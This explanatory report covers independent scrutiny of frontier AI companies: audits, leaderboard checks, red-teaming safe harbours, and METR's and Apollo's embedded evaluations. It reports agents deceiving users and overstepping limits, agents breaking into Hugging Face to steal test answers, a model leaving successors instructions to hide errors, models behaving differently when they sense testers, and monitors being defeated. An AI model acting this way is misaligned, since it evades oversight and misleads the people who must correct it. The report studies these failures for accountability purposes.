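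Kwon's explanation fits some of the requests better than others. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, so OpenAI understandably wanted to know about any money from Musk. It is harder to see why OpenAI needed Calvin's correspondence about a state bill for the lawsuit. Outsiders can't establish what OpenAI intended, but the subpoenas burdened the groups whatever the motive. A large company can hand such a demand to its legal department, while Encode had three staff and The Midas Project had one. Johnston also said that insurers had refused to cover his group because of the news about the subpoena.

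OpenAI has asked who backs its critics, and that is a fair question for anyone who grades companies. The Future of Life Institute, which accepted $10 million from Musk in 2015, also received a subpoena. Encode's president sits on the panel that awards the institute's grades. The published results do not appear to favour Musk, since the panel ranked OpenAI second of nine and gave his own company, xAI, a failing grade.

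### Testing a product and naming its maker

Researchers can also examine how a company's product behaves without relying on the company's statements. They have only black-box access, which limits what they can learn about the company's decisions but is enough to identify some flaws.

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and found that the software made far more mistakes on women with darker skin than on anyone else. They named the three companies, Microsoft, IBM and Megvii (the Chinese maker of Face++), and all three released new versions within seven months. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the share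 of faces that each product got wrong.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, first test | Darker-skinned women, second test | All faces, first test | All faces, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 6.6% |

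The claim that publicity led the three named companies to improve is quite well supported. Their errors fell sharply within months, and most of all for the group that the first study had drawn attention to. There is weaker evidence that companies which escaped publicity did nothing, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos the first time. They may have been improving too, from a worse start. Face-analysis software was also getting better generally, so some of the improvement at the three named companies would probably have happened anyway.

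The companies could also have tuned their software to do well on the test photographs. Raji and Buolamwini had to use the same set twice to make the results comparable, and by the second test the companies knew about it. A fresh set of faces would have been a stronger test of whether the products had improved for ordinary users. Amazon objected that the researchers had used an outdated version of its software and had not tested the face-matching function that police forces used.

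Even so, this is one of the few cases where outsiders measured a fault, named the companies responsible and measured it again. Conditions were favourable because each photograph had a known right answer, the test was easy to repeat, and the companies were competing for customers who could read the results. For many of the dangers people worry about with frontier models, such as help with making a weapon, researchers cannot safely publish the questions or the answers.

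### Checking the league tables

AI companies advertise their models with scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. These scores can mislead if the questions were in the training data. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and a model saw 200 of them in training. It answers 95% of those correctly and 60% of the rest, for an overall score of 67%. On new questions it would score 60%. An outsider could correct for this if the developer disclosed the size of the overlap, but none of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index adequately disclosed it.

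Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks models by visitors' votes rather than by their answers to fixed questions. A visitor types in any question, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Companies quote their rankings to customers and investors. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues used about two million of these contests to check whether the ranking was fair.

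In "The Leaderboard Illusion", Singh and colleagues found that a few large companies could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and then publish only the one they preferred. Meta tried 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Choosing among versions this way can raise a score by luck alone. When the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, the scores differed by 17 points. If the scores of identical models have a standard deviation of about 10 points, the best of 27 will average about 20 points above its true level. The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's voting data, which a developer can use to train a model to please the voters. Eighty-three open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, shared about 30% between them.

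LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this. It said that any developer may submit versions for private testing, that it had announced this policy, and that it publishes scores only for publicly available models. It also said the paper contained factual errors, including an undercount of open models. It argued that private testing benefits users by helping developers find out which version people like best.

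Part of the disagreement depends on when the votes are cast. If a model's published score rests on new votes cast after its release, any margin it gained by luck in private testing soon disappears, but it keeps the advantage of being the version that best suits the site's visitors. LMArena regards that better fit as a real improvement, while Singh and colleagues see it as skill at one particular contest. Meta gave the critics some support in April 2025, when it advertised the high rank of a Llama 4 version tuned for conversation, which differed from the one it released. LMArena then tightened its rules.

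Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which also develops models and competes in LMArena's ranking. Cohere had a motive to complain and some inside experience of private testing. But much of the analysis used data that others could examine, and LMArena was able to answer it point by point, which it could not have done with an anonymous complaint.

### Uninvited testers and the law

Testing a chatbot for dangerous behaviour often breaks its terms of use. The invented company Halden suspended people for such testing, and real companies have taken similar action. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the film illustrator Reid Southen after he showed that the generator would reproduce recognisable scenes from well-known films.

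In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues describe the risks of testing a company's AI system without its permission. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weak points.) The company can close the tester's account and end the research. It might also sue for breach of contract or under American laws against hacking and circumventing copy protection. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has instructed prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that does not bind a company, and a test for racist or sexual output may not count as security research. Few testers may ever face a lawsuit, but the risk may deter a graduate student or a small nonprofit.

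Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow set rules, such as reporting a flaw before publishing it and leaving other users' data alone. A technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts from suspension. Criminals could pretend to be researchers, so companies will not want to exempt everyone who claims to be one. Longpre and colleagues suggest that an independent body, such as a university, could vet applicants, or that companies could at least give suspended researchers a proper appeal. Either would stop a company from admitting only the testers it likes.

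Researchers who have found a flaw also need somewhere to report it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and colleagues, proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, company programmes that accept reports about more than conventional security holes, and a shared centre to pass reports on to the companies affected. The centre matters because a trick that gets past the safeguards on one company's chatbot often works on others, whose users remain exposed if the researcher tells only the first company. Publishing the trick would alert the other companies, but also people who will misuse it.

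Companies have adopted parts of this. By early 2024 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all offered some legal protection for security research, though Longpre and colleagues noted that Anthropic and Meta kept the right to decide who had acted in good faith. Wan and colleagues report that five developers (Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta and Writer) now disclose that they give outside researchers free use of their models. The Future of Life Institute says Meta's bug bounty also covers catastrophic risks.

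The 2025 transparency index contains seven questions about monitoring after release, including whether a company has published a way to report flaws and a policy on legal action against good-faith testers. IBM got full marks, so it must have published both. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI got no points on any of the seven, so testers who report flaws in their models have no published assurance that the company won't sue them.

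## What does a frontier AI audit examine, and what have the first ones shown?

People who test a chatbot without its maker's permission can find out what it does, but not who knew about a flaw or who decided to release the product anyway. An audit should answer those questions too. The auditor needs the company's cooperation to do that, and the two have to agree on what the auditor may see and publish.

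### The steps of an audit

Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the industry has no agreed standard for a rigorous audit, but Brundage and colleagues have proposed a process. Halden, the invented company whose chatbot gives dangerous help in long conversations, can serve as an example of how it might work.

Halden and its auditor would first agree on what the audit will cover. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. A single audit may cover only some of these. If Halden's audit covered only the theft of its models, the report could be entirely accurate without mentioning nerve agents.

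The auditor then needs criteria, which could come from Halden's own safety policy, the law or good practice in the industry. Halden's claim that its chatbot won't help anyone make a nerve agent is specific enough to check, but many claims about AI are not. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI systems, but was giving her own views in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that the science does not yet support talk of "auditing", at least for the risk that people lose control of AI. Companies rarely make standardised claims about that risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure it. An accountant checking a company's revenue can look up what counts as revenue, but nobody has written an equivalent definition for an AI system that would never undermine human control.

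Auditors then examine the evidence, which may include the model itself, training records, meeting minutes and interviews with staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people. He thinks an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. Halden's auditor might never find the memo about the flaw among the company's files, but the employee who wrote it could mention it in the first interview. Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team, which would make good audits expensive.

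The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes confirming a developer's work from testing a model by independent methods. To confirm Halden's results, an assessor could rerun its tests with the same questions and scoring. This can expose mistakes in how Halden ran them, but if Halden asked only standalone questions, the assessor would get the same reassuring result. A review of the tests' design might reveal that they left out long conversations. An assessor free to choose the method could test the model in long conversations.

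The auditor compares the results with the criteria and gives Halden a chance to correct factual errors, such as the auditor having tested an old version of the chatbot. Halden should have no influence over the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose that the final report state its scope, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations, and how much confidence the audit can support. Halden's board would get the full text, and the public would get a summary or redacted version. The report would also list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and a conclusion would lapse once its assumptions stopped being true. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a new review.

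### What internal access adds

In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that testers who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss too much. They can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. They also can't examine the parts of a system separately, so they may not know whether a chatbot's training or a separate filter made it refuse a request. That matters if the company uses the same model elsewhere without the filter. When they do find a fault, they often can't tell what caused it or how to fix it.

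Casper and colleagues want auditors to have two further kinds of access. White-box access lets them examine the inside of the model, including its weights, the numbers that a developer adjusts during training. They can then search for failures more systematically, study the model's internal computations, and train it further to see whether it has abilities that it doesn't normally display. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the company built and uses the model, such as its code, training data and internal test results. White-box access might reveal how Halden's safeguards fail, but auditors would need outside-the-box access to find the memo. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to state what access they had, because readers can't judge a clean result without knowing that.

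A model that scores badly on a test of dangerous abilities may lack the ability or may be underperforming on purpose, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how METR dealt with this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5. METR could also read the model's reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes before answering. An AI review of this text helped METR judge that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results might mislead. The answers raised METR's confidence, although they came from the company being tested.

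Giving auditors more access also means more people could leak or lose a company's secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as letting auditors work with a model without being able to copy it. Companies have some reason to worry, since METR's *Updates* page describes two security incidents at the organisation in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

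### Auditing the company as well as the model

An auditor with full access to one model would still miss much of what makes a company safe or dangerous. Brundage and colleagues argue that risk comes from how AI systems, computing hardware and management interact. Halden could fix the chatbot it sells and still let its engineers use a more capable model with no safeguards, or store that model where thieves could copy it. Its managers could also keep ignoring memos. An auditor who approved the chatbot and concluded that Halden was safe would be mistaking one part of the company for the whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error.

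They grade audits by how much confidence the conclusions deserve, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. AAL-2 requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, and it supports conclusions about risks across the company. They want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon.

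At AAL-3, auditors take even less on trust, and at AAL-4 less still. An auditor at AAL-4 could be sure the company wasn't deceiving it about anything important. This would require, for instance, a way to establish that the company had no other models running on computers it hadn't mentioned. Neither level is feasible yet, so a clean audit of a frontier developer still depends partly on the company's honesty.

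The Frontier Model Forum proposes a smaller role for outside assessors. Its member companies typically ask whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability and, if it has, whether their safeguards are good enough. The Forum says outside assessors can support either stage but do not replace internal safety work. For a model well below the thresholds, a limited check of the company's own tests may be enough. The Forum argues that internal teams know their systems best, and it notes that few outside organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. That shortage is a good reason to spend assessors' time where the danger seems greatest. But an assessor who works only within a plan written by the company won't examine risks that the plan leaves out.

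### METR's first industry-wide assessment

In early 2026 METR tried something closer to the organisational approach. It examined whether AI agents working inside frontier developers could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents keeps running without anyone's knowledge or permission. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks, such as writing and running software. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR takes no payment for such work, though developers give it free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

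METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the procedure. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning. Each company also shared non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small changes in response to their comments.

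METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. To assess means, or what agents could do, it used six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks and information from the companies. For motive, it looked at cases in which agents had acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* counts 44 such cases. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or appear to finish. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain lasting power, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

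Some of the evidence on opportunity came from a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents. The researcher defeated some of the monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. Current agents do much of their hard thinking in writing that a company can read. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but not one that could survive a determined effort to shut it down.

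The exercise had features of AAL-2 as Brundage and colleagues outline it, since it drew on non-public information and looked beyond individual models. It was not strictly an audit, because METR gave its opinion on a risk and did not measure the companies against stated criteria.

METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave without METR telling the public. A fifth company could therefore have joined, disliked what METR was finding and left without readers knowing. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies. METR still stands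 by its conclusions. These choices make the report more trustworthy about the industry in general than about any one company, and a customer choosing between the four would learn little from it.

### A closer look at one company

METR's next exercise ran from August to October 2026 and covered only Anthropic. This time METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI development, and whether anything was likely to slow it down. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic provided internal data over about 11 weeks.

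thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's account of its access to information at Anthropic. METR received test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, staff surveys, records of how much code staff produced and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive. Two Anthropic researchers met METR often and helped collect and analyse the data. This saved time, but it meant that METR saw much of the evidence with the help of people it was assessing.

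METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated that the company's models were now getting better at well-specified tasks at roughly double the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. On Anthropic's own version of a public index of benchmark scores, the rate had risen 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

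METR also thought AI had probably caused most of the current speed-up, but the evidence for this is weaker. It comes partly from staff estimates of how much AI helped them, which METR found hard to interpret. An earlier survey of 349 technical workers, listed in METR's *Featured Research*, shows the difficulty. The typical respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and METR warned that there were reasons to doubt figures that large. METR found no strong sign of a bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times as more data arrived.

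Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. More of the important evidence was missing than in the first exercise, though readers got a clearer account of the gaps.

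Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. This argument is serious, but it also favours the company, and outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions it justifies. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and news of faster progress may attract investors as well as alarm safety researchers.

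The exercise also produced METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which is closer to an audit opinion. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk staff (CNA, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*).

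### The Hugging Face investigation

Both of METR's exercises looked for problems that might exist, but in July 2026 investigators had to explain a known one. During a cybersecurity test, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported that the agents did it to steal the solutions to the test.

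METR responded that an outside investigation of such an incident should establish which models took part, what safeguards were running, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether they deceived anyone or worked together. Investigators should also look for causes in the models' training, which METR said would require outsiders to run the models themselves and analyse the training data. A company's own summary would not be enough, because it would cover only the explanations the company had thought of or was willing to consider.

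On 26 August METR published a brief investigation of its own into how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. METR lists it as a partnership, its label for work that involves a developer, as opposed to tests it runs without one. Outsiders generally need a company's cooperation to study its internal agents, because the records are on the company's systems.

In any such investigation, what the agents did is easier to establish than why they did it. Investigators can follow actions in a log, but they have to infer motives from what the agents wrote, and an agent's written reasoning may not reflect everything that influenced it. The volume of material can also be a problem. If a group of agents left 50,000 messages, one person reading a message a minute would need about 21 working weeks of 40 hours to read them all. A brief investigation would then have to sample the messages or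 let AI tools do much of the reading, and either method can miss the few messages that matter most.

An investigation of this kind can explain one failure in detail but can't show how often similar failures go unnoticed. Finding that out requires testing the safeguards before the next incident. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several new weaknesses during a three-week test of the system OpenAI uses to detect misbehaviour by its internal agents.

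### Models that recognise a test

Even an auditor with excellent access has to assume that a model behaves in a test roughly as it does elsewhere. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports that when the person asking seemed to work at an AI lab, the models tended to give more cautious answers and to reason at greater length and more critically. The differences were small on average, and recognising a person is not quite the same as recognising a test, but AI lab employees often do the testing.

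A small change in a model's behaviour can matter a lot when the tester is looking for something rare. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary conversations but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those. The tester would see misbehaviour in only 0.2% of test conversations, and would have about a 55% chance of seeing none in 300. If the model never recognised a test, the chance of seeing none would be about 0.2%.

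Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person they were talking to. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said this is no longer visible in newer models. METR judged that reading models' reasoning was likely to work for monitoring them on hard tasks. Both can be right, since a model may need to write out its steps to solve a hard problem but not to recognise who is asking.

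Chiodo proposes observing models when nothing signals that they are being watched. Steinhardt doubts that sampling ordinary conversations is enough, because it does not reveal new problems before they happen. An auditor probably needs both samples of real conversations and artificial tests, though the samples raise privacy concerns that the tests avoid.

### Tests that predict real use poorly

A test can also mislead even when the model does not detect that it is being tested. Many cybersecurity tests require a model to find text hidden in a computer system. The Frontier Model Forum advises reviewers to ask whether such exercises measure the ability to attack real targets or just skill at puzzles. Reviewers should also ask what kind of user a test assumes, since a model that gives an expert little help may greatly help a beginner, or the other way round.

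Tests tend to favour tasks that are easy to mark, which can make models look more capable at other work than they are. METR found that agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They did markedly worse on tasks that required strategic judgement or anticipating an opponent. Some apparent successes were false because the agent had cheated. METR's finding about Anthropic's speed likewise applies to well-specified tasks, and progress on vaguer research problems could be slower.

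Tests can also underestimate danger because they are small. If Halden's chatbot gave dangerous help in one long conversation out of 1,000, a tester who held 500 long conversations would have about a 61% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If a million customers each held one, the chatbot would give dangerous help about 1,000 times.

For its first report, METR put little weight on benchmarks that try to measure whether a model is inclined to misbehave. One reason for caution, according to Cotra, is that a company's training may simply have taught its models to do well on them. METR relied more on incidents, including some that companies had reported to it privately. Incidents from actual use are better evidence of how agents behave at work, but METR could learn of the private ones only if a company had noticed them and chosen to report them.

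## How much can evaluators working inside the companies see and say?

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company with access to some of its internal systems, records and staff. These evaluators may find incidents that the company overlooked or kept quiet. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to allow embedded evaluators. The value of that promise depends on both what evaluators may look at and what they may publish, since a company can give broad access but restrict publication, or the reverse.

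### What tests of a finished model miss

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout its training and normally release the last one to the public. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside evaluators until recently often tested only that final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, argues that this is too late.

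By the time an outsider receives the finished model, the company's own staff may have been using it for a long time. A badly behaved model could already have started a rogue deployment inside the company or tampered with the training of its successor. An outsider with access only to the finished model also can't tell whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff use it, or what staff do when a monitor raises a warning. Apollo adds that models may recognise when they are being tested. It thinks no test of a final checkpoint could have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

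OpenAI has itself described a problem that appeared during training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving its future versions instructions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user.

A model can pick up such a habit through reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which its answers are scored and it becomes more likely to produce the kind that score well. If the scoring program marks down answers that admit a mistake, the model may learn to conceal its mistakes. Someone testing only the finished model would have to guess the situations in which it does this, but someone with the training records could find the point at which the concealment began, read the answers that earned high scores, and question the checkpoints saved before and after. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)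 cites its earlier work with OpenAI on a related problem, in which models could increasingly favour the preferences of whatever was grading them over users' instructions as reinforcement learning went on.

Apollo Research calls this kind of inspection a training-run assessment. It covers intermediate checkpoints, the model's attempts at its training tasks, the reward signals and, perhaps most importantly, how the developer responded to warning signs. If staff noticed the concealment and only penalised the phrases that gave it away, the model might go on hiding mistakes in less obvious words. The final checkpoint would then look more honest than it was, and an outsider would need the records to find out why.

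### The September pledges and the Forum's conditions

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators whether or not other companies did the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes this as a pledge of "employee-level access". Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. He called this "employee-like access", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

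Neither phrase is precise. A new engineer and the head of a safety team are both employees, but they see very different things. Employees also can't normally publish what they learn at work, so a promise to treat evaluators like employees doesn't settle what evaluators may tell the public. OpenAI said on 22 September that outside groups would be able to assess its models during training, but at first it named no partner and set no terms of access, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*.

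More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had by then signed an open letter with a more exact standard, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They welcomed the companies' new interest in embedding, citing posts by Amodei and Altman and also by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. They then set out five conditions:

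- **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. No frontier developer owns or governs them or does other significant business with them, and no payment depends on what they find.
- **Range.** Companies admit several organisations with expertise in different risks, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with company staff.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. The company has a limited time to redact, and may do so only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
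- **Protection.** The company does not punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and they can count on keeping both their funding and their freedom from retaliatory lawsuits.
- **Access.** Evaluators get the same relevant systems, data, tools and rooms as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments. They can also talk candidly and privately with relevant staff.

The condition on access removes most of the vagueness in the two pledges, because it specifies which employee's access the evaluator's should resemble. A company could check whether it meets the condition by listing what its head of risk assessment can open that the evaluator can't. The signatories would exempt data belonging to customers and other third parties.

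Some signatories, including Transluce's Jacob Steinhardt and a member of METR's policy staff, work for evaluators and so have an interest in wider access, although everyone signed in a personal capacity. Apollo took a similar position eleven days later, writing that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. But none of the five conditions would be unusual in a serious inspection, and the signatories say that embedding should add to broader access for independent researchers, not replace it.

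### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for what it called a first phase. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the work supports its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement six technology companies signed in September. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, noticed that the company did not mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI also used more modest wording than before, saying assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

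The four agreements differ a good deal. The table draws on OpenAI's announcement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, and on two news accounts, Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Organisation | What it examines | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
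| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Code, data, training records and checkpoints, for agreed models, periods and questions; approved staff |
| METR | Harmful or unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment would test OpenAI's monitors | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
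| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are good enough; in 2027, how the results affect decisions to release a model | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

METR seems to have the most freedom. Within the training run it is examining, it can set its own priorities and decide how to search, rather than only checking answers to OpenAI's questions. But OpenAI chose the run, and acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR wrote then that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

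Goodfire's role is hard to describe as a check. It specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve the models, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the Forum's signatories want evaluators to have no other significant business with the developer, and Goodfire's assessment is mostly a service to OpenAI.

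OpenAI partly meets the Forum's condition on range by involving four organisations. But it limited the first phase to how models behave during training and internal use and how well its safeguards work, so all four are looking at related problems. None of them is assigned to find out whether criminals could use a released model to make a weapon.

Apollo published the most detailed terms. Six of its researchers are to work within OpenAI for four months and assess four claims:

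1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert human control.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview about confidential matters, though Apollo can suggest names. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessors must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation with anyone else at the company who approaches them. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) adds that the parties must keep a record of formal conversations and that Apollo works on OpenAI's equipment.

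None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale. These messages are useful evidence because staff write most of them without an assessor in mind. For example, a company's written policy might require staff to stop a training run when a monitor raises an alarm. An assessor who could read the messages from the night of an alarm could see whether staff stopped the run, argued about it or ignored the alarm.

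Apollo has better terms for publishing its findings on OpenAI than METR and Redwood Research had earlier in 2026. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that after a pilot in July and August, METR and Redwood Research could publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. Apollo plans two public reports that will include its methods, its conclusions and the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

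### From a conversation to a published finding

Apollo's strictest rule covers what it learns from conversations with employees. It can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this an attestation) or if Apollo can establish it independently.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a monitor for misbehaving agents was switched off for a weekend while staff were using an unreleased model. If the engineer is not on the approved list and approached the researcher, the conversation should have paused before this came up and resumed only after Apollo had told OpenAI. If the engineer is on the list, Apollo has learned something important but can't yet publish it.

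Apollo could ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI gives one, Apollo can include the finding in the report, subject to redaction. For instance, OpenAI might ask Apollo to leave out the monitor's name and method, but readers would still learn that the monitor had been off for two days.

If OpenAI declines, Apollo can look for other evidence, such as monitoring records with entries for Friday and Monday but none for the weekend. It could then publish the gap without relying on the engineer's account. But Apollo has access only to agreed models and periods. If that weekend falls outside them, or OpenAI withholds the records for security reasons, Apollo has only the engineer's account.

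In that case, the evaluator can report that it asked for an attestation, that OpenAI declined, and that the refusal limits what it can conclude about internal use. It can't report that the monitor was off, so readers would know that something is missing but not what it is.

Readers can learn something from such a notice, but less than they might think. Suppose that one in ten of the matters Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm is a serious failure, and that OpenAI declines to confirm 60% of the serious failures because they are embarrassing and 20% of the harmless matters because the details are confidential. After a refusal, the chance that the matter was serious is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.18), or 25%. Readers would be right to worry more than they did when the chance was 10%, but three in four refusals would still concern harmless matters.

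The rule has a reasonable purpose. Employees misremember, exaggerate and pass on things they only half understand, and an assessor who published their casual remarks would make mistakes and soon find employees avoiding them. Good reporters also look for a second source, but when a company disputes an allegation, Reuters can print both the allegation and the denial and let readers judge. Apollo can't do that with a conversation, so an outside reporter could end up telling the public more about that weekend than six researchers working inside the company.

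### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Von Arx objects that OpenAI has called people "employees" who can't do what employees do. "Imagine being an 'employee'", she told NPR, with no Slack and only approved colleagues to talk to about company information. She values interviews because staff can tell outsiders what the outsiders are missing. An assessor who must choose interviewees in advance from a list the company controls is less likely to meet someone who knows about a problem that nobody had thought to look for.

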